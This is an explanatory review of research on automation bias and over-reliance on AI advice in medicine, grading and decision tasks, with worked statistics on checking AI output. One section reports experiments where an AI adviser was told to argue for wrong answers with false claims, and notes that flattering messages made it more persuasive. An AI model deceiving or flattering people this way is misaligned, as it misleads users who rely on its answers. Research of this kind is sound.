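*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks, which guides the patient's next steps. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

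| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the AI was simulated, its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez therefore treats the result as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of how much harm such advice does in routine screening.

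The experiment also had no condition without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted, so the 79.7% includes any help from correct suggestions, and the published figures don't show how well the inexperienced readers would have done on their own. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40, so the readers would be better off with the AI as long as it was wrong less than a third of the time. If they would have rated 75% correctly, the AI would make them worse once its error rate passed about 8%.

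Two smaller studies did compare reading with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both ways. For scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

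The other study, which Sánchez reviews, concerned errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they looked at these cases less often and for less time with AI. The readers seem to have taken the missing flag as a sign that nothing was wrong, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention. However, the group was small, and the researchers had chosen the cases to include many AI errors.

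Experience helped in every study that compared readers by experience, but more in some than in others. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents early in their training chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Early-stage residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 on a five-point scale, and advanced residents' was 1.

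Surprisingly, these residents resisted wrong advice much better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, probably because their task was easier. The text described the findings, so the residents did not have to find anything in an image. The wrong risk estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, so someone who knew what the findings meant could see that they were absurd.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore come from the difficulty of judging any advice about a hard case.

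### Physicians with a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

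Physicians who saw planted errors in half of their cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who saw none, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include cases without planted errors, so the effect was probably larger in the cases that had them. If the errors affected only those cases, the raw gap of 11.6 points in reasoning scores would correspond to a gap of about 23 points in them.

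The course did not fully protect these physicians from automation bias, but it may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the physicians exposed to AI errors did worse than they would have done without the AI.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared doctors' diagnoses with and without visible AI advice. Thirteen family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and produced suggestions every time, but the doctors could see them in only some consultations. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8% of the time if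 not. About seven in ten of the apparent cases of automation bias would therefore have happened anyway, because the consultation led the doctor and the AI to the same wrong diagnosis. The 17-point difference is the estimated influence of the AI, but with so few doctors it could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without it could not use other reference aids, and the study's listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

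### Evidence from real clinics

Outside experiments, researchers have to wait for real errors or look for other signs of automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

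Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, examined whether doctors copied a chatbot's text in a field trial with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. In two of the trial's three groups, the chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. The researchers tested whether a classifier could identify from the specialists' own notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.57 (1 is perfect). Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the AI's text directly.

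The result is evidence against wholesale copying, which would probably have left traces of the chatbot's style or habits in the notes. It is much weaker evidence about automation bias, because a doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis without thinking writes the same diagnosis as one who has worked it out. The reports substantially agreed with the specialists' notes on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and open disagreement was rare, partly because many notes were blank. To find automation bias, the researchers would have needed to know what doctors wrote when the chatbot was wrong.

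### Pairs that do worse than one of their members

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

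The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to show gains. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, as happened when the reviewer's overrides made the essay marks less accurate.

These experiments mostly predate capable chatbots, but a later trial by Goh and colleagues found the same pattern in a more extreme form. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Automation bias can hardly explain the physicians' results, because they would have scored higher if they had followed the model more closely. Human-AI pairs can underperform because people reject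 good advice as well as accept bad advice, and a remedy for one problem may make the other worse.

Large clinical trials show that AI can still be worth using. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Some radiologists may have missed cancers because the AI failed to flag them, but if so, the additional cancers found outnumbered those missed. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own performance.

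Using AI may gradually weaken the skill people need to check it. Sánchez also reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In examinations without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards. The drop could reflect a loss of skill, but a change in the mix of patients could also explain it.

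### Do explanations help?

In theory, a person who sees the reasons for an AI's answer can reject the answer when the reasons are bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each might correct the other's mistakes.

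The human-AI pairs outperformed both people alone and AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. In this experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in pairs' performance when the AI provided explanations.

Explanations may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Many methods compute an approximate explanation after the model makes its prediction. Sánchez notes that small changes to the input can alter such explanations, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. So a doctor who finds the highlighted part of a scan convincing may not have checked anything the model used.

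Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often ignore explanations because reading them takes effort. If an explanation doesn't make the AI's answer much easier to check, people may as well accept the answer or work it out themselves. On this view, over-reliance is partly a choice people make by weighing effort against benefit, so it should fall when checking gets easier or a correct answer is worth more.

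They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In a simple maze, people can check the answer at a glance, so an explanation saves them little work. In a difficult maze, an explanation that draws a line along the proposed route saves a lot of work, because a line to the wrong exit has to cross a wall. Explanations that made checking easier reduced over-reliance in the difficult mazes. Over-reliance also fell when people could earn more for a correct answer.

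The same calculation applies to marking essays. Suppose the machine gives the wrong mark 10% of the time, and correcting a wrong mark is worth an hour of the marker's time. A full re-mark that always finds the error is worth 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes on average but takes ten minutes, so she should skip it. If an explanation let her find half of the errors in a two-minute check, the check would be worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, so she should do it. The explanation would have to point her to an error she could confirm, such as an invented quotation.

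*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, in general, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, but highlighted words in a hotel review do not, because they show what influenced the classifier and not whether the guest stayed at the hotel. Fok and Weld think that most decisions resemble the hotel review, and that no method of explanation can make them easy to verify. Their argument also supports giving people material to check, such as evidence without a verdict for fact-checking raters, or arguments for both answers for people who oversee AI.

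An explanation that passes the test reduces over-reliance rather than reliance in general, because it shows people which answers are right as well as which are wrong. However, the best evidence for this comes from mazes, where anyone can be certain of the answer by following the line.

Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. Suppose a marker accepts a mark from a machine that is far more accurate than she is, and the mark turns out to be wrong. She over-relied judging by the outcome, but her strategy was right unless she had some way of telling that this mark was suspect. Experiments like Dratsch's judge by the outcome, since they count how often people go along with wrong suggestions.

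### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before the machine can influence them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and, with help from a simulated AI, chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

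People in the three forcing conditions followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and these designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A remedy that makes people follow wrong advice less often might also make them follow right advice less often. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found this problem among 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have become attached to their first answers, a risk that Schoeffer and colleagues warn about.

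As with overrides, relying less on the machine across the board does more harm than good when the machine is usually right. Having people give their own answer before they see the machine's therefore makes most sense where they are more accurate than the machine or have information it lacks.

First answers can also be useful without changing anyone's mind. Liu and colleagues describe a method of supervising trainee doctors in which the trainees state their own reasoning before they see an AI's recommendation, so a supervisor can see what each would have done alone. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they answered first, presumably because they had to read every X-ray anyway. The marker would have to mark all 1,000 essays herself to give a first answer on each, so she could use this method only on her fifty.

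### Showing how sure the machine is

If a machine's confidence varies from answer to answer, displaying it could help people choose which answers to check. According to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his study, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Confidence scores could help the marker use the fifty re-marks on long essays, where the machine errs most, but only if the scores are lower for those essays.

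Fluent wording from language models can hide this information. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's estimates of whether the answers were right. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

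The researchers then reworded the explanations to sound hesitant when the model's internal confidence was low and firm when it was high. People's estimates came closer to the models' true accuracy, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement is more valuable, because a warning that merely made people doubt every answer would not produce it. But the study measured people's estimates of accuracy, and people do not always act on such estimates, as Dietvorst and colleagues found when they asked people to bet.

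The exact wording may also matter. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite research by Kim and others in which a model's "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely on it less when it was wrong, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective. They then tested how finely a system should show its uncertainty. They gave 192 people with degrees but no medical jobs eight difficult medical questions each, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each word that darkened as the model became less certain. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

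| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shading on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

No display reduced over-reliance, which would have lowered the third column without lowering the second. Shading the words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. The single score seems to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the differences between displays on this measure were not statistically significant. Final accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group.

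The scores for each step did reduce outside checking. People who saw them followed links about 40% less often, and searched the web more than a quarter less often, than people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people assess the answer without leaving the page. But the language model produced the scores itself, so people were partly replacing an outside check with the model's rating of its own work. Such ratings are often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately kept answers that were wrong despite the model's high confidence.

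This group searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, while people who were not shown the uncertainty searched about equally often for both. Yet the group that saw it was no more accurate, perhaps because the questions were too hard for a quick search to settle. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right, the average score from guessing.

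## What people learn when only some judgments are checked

A marker who accepts a machine's marks for 950 essays without reading them may use the machine for years. What she learns about it depends on which of its marks someone later confirms or corrects.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn from an AI adviser's record, with and without being told the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were so hard that students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing.

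Participants then discussed five of the questions with the AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

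In the first experiment, 123 students got feedback after every conversation, and in the second, 128 students got none. Both experiments ended on a question the participant was unsure about. The third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and ended on the question that each participant had most confidently answered correctly. Participants had been 95% sure of that answer on average, and the adviser tried to talk them out of it. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation.

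| Last question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

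People followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record when they got feedback, but the record made no measurable difference when they didn't. In the last row, they followed the adviser with the bad record more often (48% versus 38%), but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

In the third experiment, everyone who followed the adviser on the last question gave up a right answer, so the group that had feedback and a reliable adviser made the most mistakes on that question. Their deference was understandable, because the adviser had been right all four times before, including twice when they were confidently wrong. Feedback had taught them how reliable the adviser had been so far, but it did not help them spot its first false claim.

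In the first experiment, 61% of students still followed an adviser that they had just seen make four mistakes in four conversations. On average, students with this adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they relied on it more than they trusted it. In the second experiment, people who got no feedback thought the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the other two, but they followed all three equally.

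People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and gain trust as it proved itself. Reliance fell mainly when feedback exposed errors. This helps explain the second row of the table, because people who never learn of an error have little reason to change how much they rely on the adviser.

About half of the students in the third experiment saw a one-line hint instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed hints from a source that had always been right and 6% followed hints from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can therefore learn from feedback whether to follow a simple hint, but the same wrong answer is much more persuasive when it comes in a conversation.

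The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers, other participants given the same instructions. The decision-makers, adults recruited online, all received feedback. They ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of those with a human. In the last conversation, 90% switched to the answer of an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, which did not clearly differ.

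This does not show that people would trust an AI over a knowledgeable person. The human advisers had struggled with the same questions, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as one adviser's claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. People may give advisers who argue like that little credit for turning out to be right.

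All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from students at one American university, because the fourth experiment did not include a no-feedback group. The researchers did not pay participants for correct answers. Participants also had only five short conversations in one sitting, which is far less experience than months of using a chatbot. The design also removed a clue that people might otherwise have used.

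### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions that the participant had answered correctly and two that she had answered wrongly, all with high confidence. An adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with two of her four initial answers, so she could not tell them apart by counting agreements.

When people do better than chance, agreement does carry some information. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula for two-option questions. If a reviewer is right with probability *a*, a machine is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

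agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A reviewer who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate machine on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of cases, and with a 60% accurate machine on 54%.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Agreement with a 90% accurate machine | Agreement with a 60% accurate machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
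| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |

The gap in agreement is the gap in accuracy multiplied by 2*a* − 1, so it shrinks as the reviewer gets worse and disappears if she is guessing. A smaller gap takes more cases to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two machines at the conventional level of significance, she would need about 30 cases from each machine if she knew the right answers, and about 260 from each if she could only count agreements.

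She will also underrate a good machine if she treats how often it agrees with her as its accuracy, since the 90% accurate machine agrees with her only 66% of the time. She could correct for this by solving the formula for *b*, but she would have to know her own accuracy. If she is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time, her corrected estimate for the 90% accurate machine is only 70%.

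Counting mainly the cases she feels sure about can help her tell the two machines apart. Suppose she is sure of half her answers and gets 90% of those right, and guesses the rest. On the half she is sure of, she agrees with one machine 24 percentage points more often than with the other, twice the difference over all the cases. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something like this, giving an agreement or disagreement more weight when they are confident in their own answer. This works only if people are more accurate when they are more confident, which was hardly true in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. When their participants were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time.

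Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn this way by asking 46 participants which of two boxes contained more dots, over 500 trials. The task adjusted its difficulty to keep participants right about 71% of the time. Two of their four virtual advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%, which by the formula gives agreement rates of about 62% and 54%. Participants rated the more accurate advisers as more competent, and feedback made no clear difference to these ratings. But among the 23 people who had no feedback, the effect of accuracy was not statistically significant when tested separately (p = 0.07), so the study is only modest evidence that people can identify the better adviser without feedback.

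There is better evidence that agreement affects how much people rely on a machine. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. The first 20 cases were ones on which most people confidently gave the same answer. Each worker saw predictions from one of three models, all of which were right on 70% of these cases. The researchers arranged the models' errors so that each would agree with the workers at a different rate, and the resulting rates were 90%, 67% and 45%.

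All three models then made identical predictions on ten harder cases. Workers whose model had agreed with them most were more likely to switch to its answer than those whose model had agreed least, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They relied on it more whether it was right or wrong. They also rated it more accurate, although it was no more accurate than the other two.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. How much participants relied on the model then depended mostly on that figure, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a clear effect. A single overall accuracy figure, if properly measured, may therefore be enough to stop people judging a machine by how often it agrees with them.

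Agreement misleads most when reviewer and machine make the same errors. If a reviewer is right on 70 of 100 cases, a machine that is right on 90 can agree with her on at most 80, because it must be right on at least 20 of the cases she gets wrong. A machine that is right on only 60 can agree with her on up to 90, if it shares all 30 of her errors and adds ten of its own. In that case she would rate the worse machine higher, and its answers would never expose her errors. This might happen to an essay marker whose machine was trained on her own past marks.

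According to *Psychology of advisor choice*, Pescetelli and Yeung also found that when two advisers are equally accurate and people get no feedback, the adviser who agrees with them more often has more influence. The preference extends to whom people ask for advice. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine experiments in which 360 people got to know two advisers and then chose between them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed more often, people who had received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, some people preferred accuracy and others preferred agreement.

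An adviser can also deliberately tell people what they already believe. Jaquiery and Yeung warn that people will then trust it more than its accuracy deserves. Flattery may have a similar effect. In conversations studied by Jones and colleagues, an AI that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to win the argument, though the researchers did not randomly assign flattery.

### The applicants nobody sees again

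A reviewer can count how often she and a model agree across all the cases she judges, but with selective feedback she may learn the outcomes of only some of them. Lu and Yin give the example of a model that recommends rejecting a college applicant. If the applicant is rejected, the reviewer can't see how the applicant would have done at the college.

The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed this problem in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) to explain why people remain confident in their judgment when research like Meehl's shows how often it is poor. Part of their answer was that the outcomes people see can make poor judgment look good.

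Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places on a course, and 700 of the applicants would succeed if admitted. The selector has no skill and in effect picks at random.

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted (100) | 70 | 30 |
| Turned away (900) | 630 | 270 |

The selector sees only the first row. Seven in ten of her choices turn out well, which may feel like evidence of good judgment, and she never learns that 630 of the applicants she turned away would also have succeeded. To tell whether she chose well, someone would have to compare her 70% success rate with the rate among the applicants she rejected, which is also 70%. A skilled selector can have a record that looks worse. If only 200 of the 1,000 applicants would succeed, a selector whose choices succeeded 40% of the time would be doing twice as well as chance but would still see more failures than successes.

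Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out that being accepted can itself help people succeed. If 30 of 100 admitted students would have failed without good teaching, and the teaching helped half of them succeed, the selector would see 85 successes even with no skill at choosing students.

An admissions formula can also build up a record that makes it look better than it is. The college could test it by admitting some rejected applicants at random. If it admitted 50 and about 35 succeeded, the formula would be no better than a lottery. If only 15 did, the formula would be picking out better students. But some of the students admitted for the test would fail, and in other settings such a test could be dangerous. The bail researchers avoided the need for one by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

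Selective feedback can also give a false picture of which errors a machine makes. Suppose an essay-marking machine wrongly fails 50 students and wrongly passes another 50. If 40 of the wrongly failed students appeal and no one else does, the marker will hear about 40 harsh errors and no lenient ones. She may ask for a more lenient machine, although this one was too lenient as often as it was too harsh.

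### What fifty clean checks can show

The marker can avoid this distortion by choosing essays at random and re-marking them herself. If the machine's true error rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample still allows at 95% confidence:

highest error rate = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

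| Random checks, no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After the first few rows, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of checks. So even if she re-marks fifty essays and finds no errors, a pile of 1,000 could still plausibly contain more than 50 wrong marks. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 clean checks, or 258 if she cares only about this pile of 1,000, because each essay she checks leaves fewer that could contain errors. A sample that contains errors doesn't give a more precise estimate. If she finds five in fifty, the machine's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

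These figures assume that she recognises every error she looks at. If she caught only 30% of wrong marks, as the earlier reviewer did, the true error rate could be as high as 19% even if she found no errors in fifty checks. Someone could measure her catch rate by planting known errors among the marks. The figures also apply only to the machine she tested. If the supplier updates it, or the next year's essays are of a different kind, her clean sample may no longer indicate how accurate the marks are.

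### Random checks and suspicious cases

A marker finds about five of the essay machine's errors in fifty random checks, compared with about 19 in fifty checks of long essays. If she wants to correct as many marks as possible, she should check only long essays.

She would then have a poor estimate of the machine's overall accuracy. Finding 19 errors in 50 suggests an error rate of 38%, but the true rate for the whole pile is 10%. If she used that estimate to decide whether to keep the machine, she might abandon one that was more accurate than she is. She also would not notice if the machine began to fail on short essays.

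As a compromise, she can check a random sample from each group, for example 40 long essays and ten short ones. She should find 15 or 16 errors. She can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the pile. With error rates of 3% for short essays and 38% for long ones, the estimate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 38% = 10%. But ten short essays are too few for a precise estimate. Even if she finds no errors in those ten, the error rate on short essays could still be as high as 26%.

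Many reviewers have no such groups and check whatever looks wrong to them. This finds errors they can recognise on sight but misses the ones they would have made themselves. If a marker and the machine both overrate confident prose, a confident but empty essay with a high mark will not look suspicious to the marker. Even a random check won't expose that error if the marker re-marks the essay with the same bias, so some of the random sample should go to a second marker.

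### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a mark is wrong with probability *r*, and leaving it wrong does harm *H*. A check costs *c* and corrects a wrong mark with probability *d*, but it also changes a right mark to a wrong one with probability *f*. If the reviewer leaves the mark alone, the expected harm is *rH*. If she checks it, the expected harm is *r*(1 − *d*)*H* from errors she misses plus (1 − *r*)*fH* from marks she spoils. The check is worth making when the reduction in harm is greater than the cost:

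*rdH* − (1 − *r*)*fH* > *c*

The simpler rule used for automation bias left out the second term, the harm done by needless corrections. This harm can outweigh the benefit of checking. For the reviewer whose overrides lowered accuracy from 90% to 84%, each check removed an average of 0.03*H* of harm and added 0.09*H*.

The next table applies the full rule to the essays for two markers. As before, a re-mark takes ten minutes, and the harm from a wrong mark is equivalent to an hour of the marker's time. One marker is always right. The other is right 85% of the time, makes errors unrelated to the machine's, and always replaces the machine's mark with her own.

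| Essays | Machine's error rate | Value of a re-mark, perfect marker | Value of a re-mark, 85% accurate marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3% | 1.8 minutes | −7.2 minutes |
| Any essay at random | 10% | 6 minutes | −3 minutes |
| Long | 38% | 22.8 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

For either marker, only the long essays are worth the ten minutes it takes to check them. A perfect marker should check an essay whenever the chance of an error is above *c*/*H*, which here is one in six.

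This rule, under which nobody should check essays at random, counts only the benefit to the essay being checked. The marker also learns about the machine from each check, and that can be worth much more. Suppose she thinks a new machine is equally likely to be good (wrong 5% of the time) or poor (wrong 30% of the time), and that she could mark all 1,000 essays herself without error, taking 10 minutes for each. The average loss from the machine's errors would be 10.5 minutes per essay, slightly more than the time needed to mark by hand, so without further information she should not use it.

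She could first re-mark ten random essays, and use the machine for the other 990 only if she finds no more than one error. She would then keep a good machine 91% of the time and a poor one 15% of the time. The expected total of her own time and the machine's remaining errors, both counted in minutes, falls to about 7,400. The ten checks save her the equivalent of 43 hours, although under the rule for single essays each check is worth only half a minute more than the time it takes.

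Random checks help her more when many essays are still to come and when she is unsure about the machine, so they are most valuable when a machine is new or has just changed. Once she knows its error rate well, she can spend most of her time on the essays where it is likely to be wrong.

### How often people check AI output

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that helps researchers review scientific literature and stops at set points until they approve its work. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The survey was small and recorded only what people said they would do, but it shows how an approval step can fail, since researchers can click to continue without reading the papers.

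Far more people reported checking in Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys's (2025) *Alignment Debt*, a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had run into problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified the AI's output, compared with 80.8% of the others. People may have learned to check after getting unreliable answers. But people who check may also discover more of them, and some who reported no problems may have received just as many without noticing.

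People who say they verify AI output may also fail to check a particular answer. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people did not do a web search for many wrong medical answers.

Oyemike and colleagues treat verification as work that falls to users when a system is unreliable. They asked how many sources people consulted but did not measure the time or money this took. They explain that checking may take more of both in some places because mobile data can be expensive, connections fail, and reliable local sources may be scarce or behind a paywall. If these problems doubled the time for a check in the essay example from ten minutes to twenty, someone whose checks catch every error should check an answer only if the chance of an error was above one in three.

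## Graders: exam markers and raters of AI answers

The marker in the earlier examples could find a machine's errors by re-marking essays. Real markers can't be as sure that they have found an error, because a colleague might disagree with both them and the machine. Raters of AI answers face a milder version of this problem, since a factual claim is easier to settle than the quality of an argument.

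### What counts as the right mark

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a British psychology degree in which first and second markers' marks correlated between 0.47 and 0.93 in compulsory courses, and less in optional ones. Agreement was far lower in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), where five experienced markers each marked 60 scripts of five short physics essays. Two markers' marks for the same script differed by 6.8 out of 100 on average, and the correlation between their rankings of the scripts was only 0.054. By contrast, three people who marked answers to short school and textbook physics questions all gave the same mark 77% of the time.

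Disagreement between markers limits how accurate any machine can appear. Suppose two markers' marks correlate *r*, and their disagreements are random. If a machine perfectly reproduced the average opinion of a very large panel of such markers, its correlation with the average mark of *k* of them would be

highest possible correlation = √(*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

| Correlation between two markers | Perfect machine against one marker | Perfect machine against the average of five |
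|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

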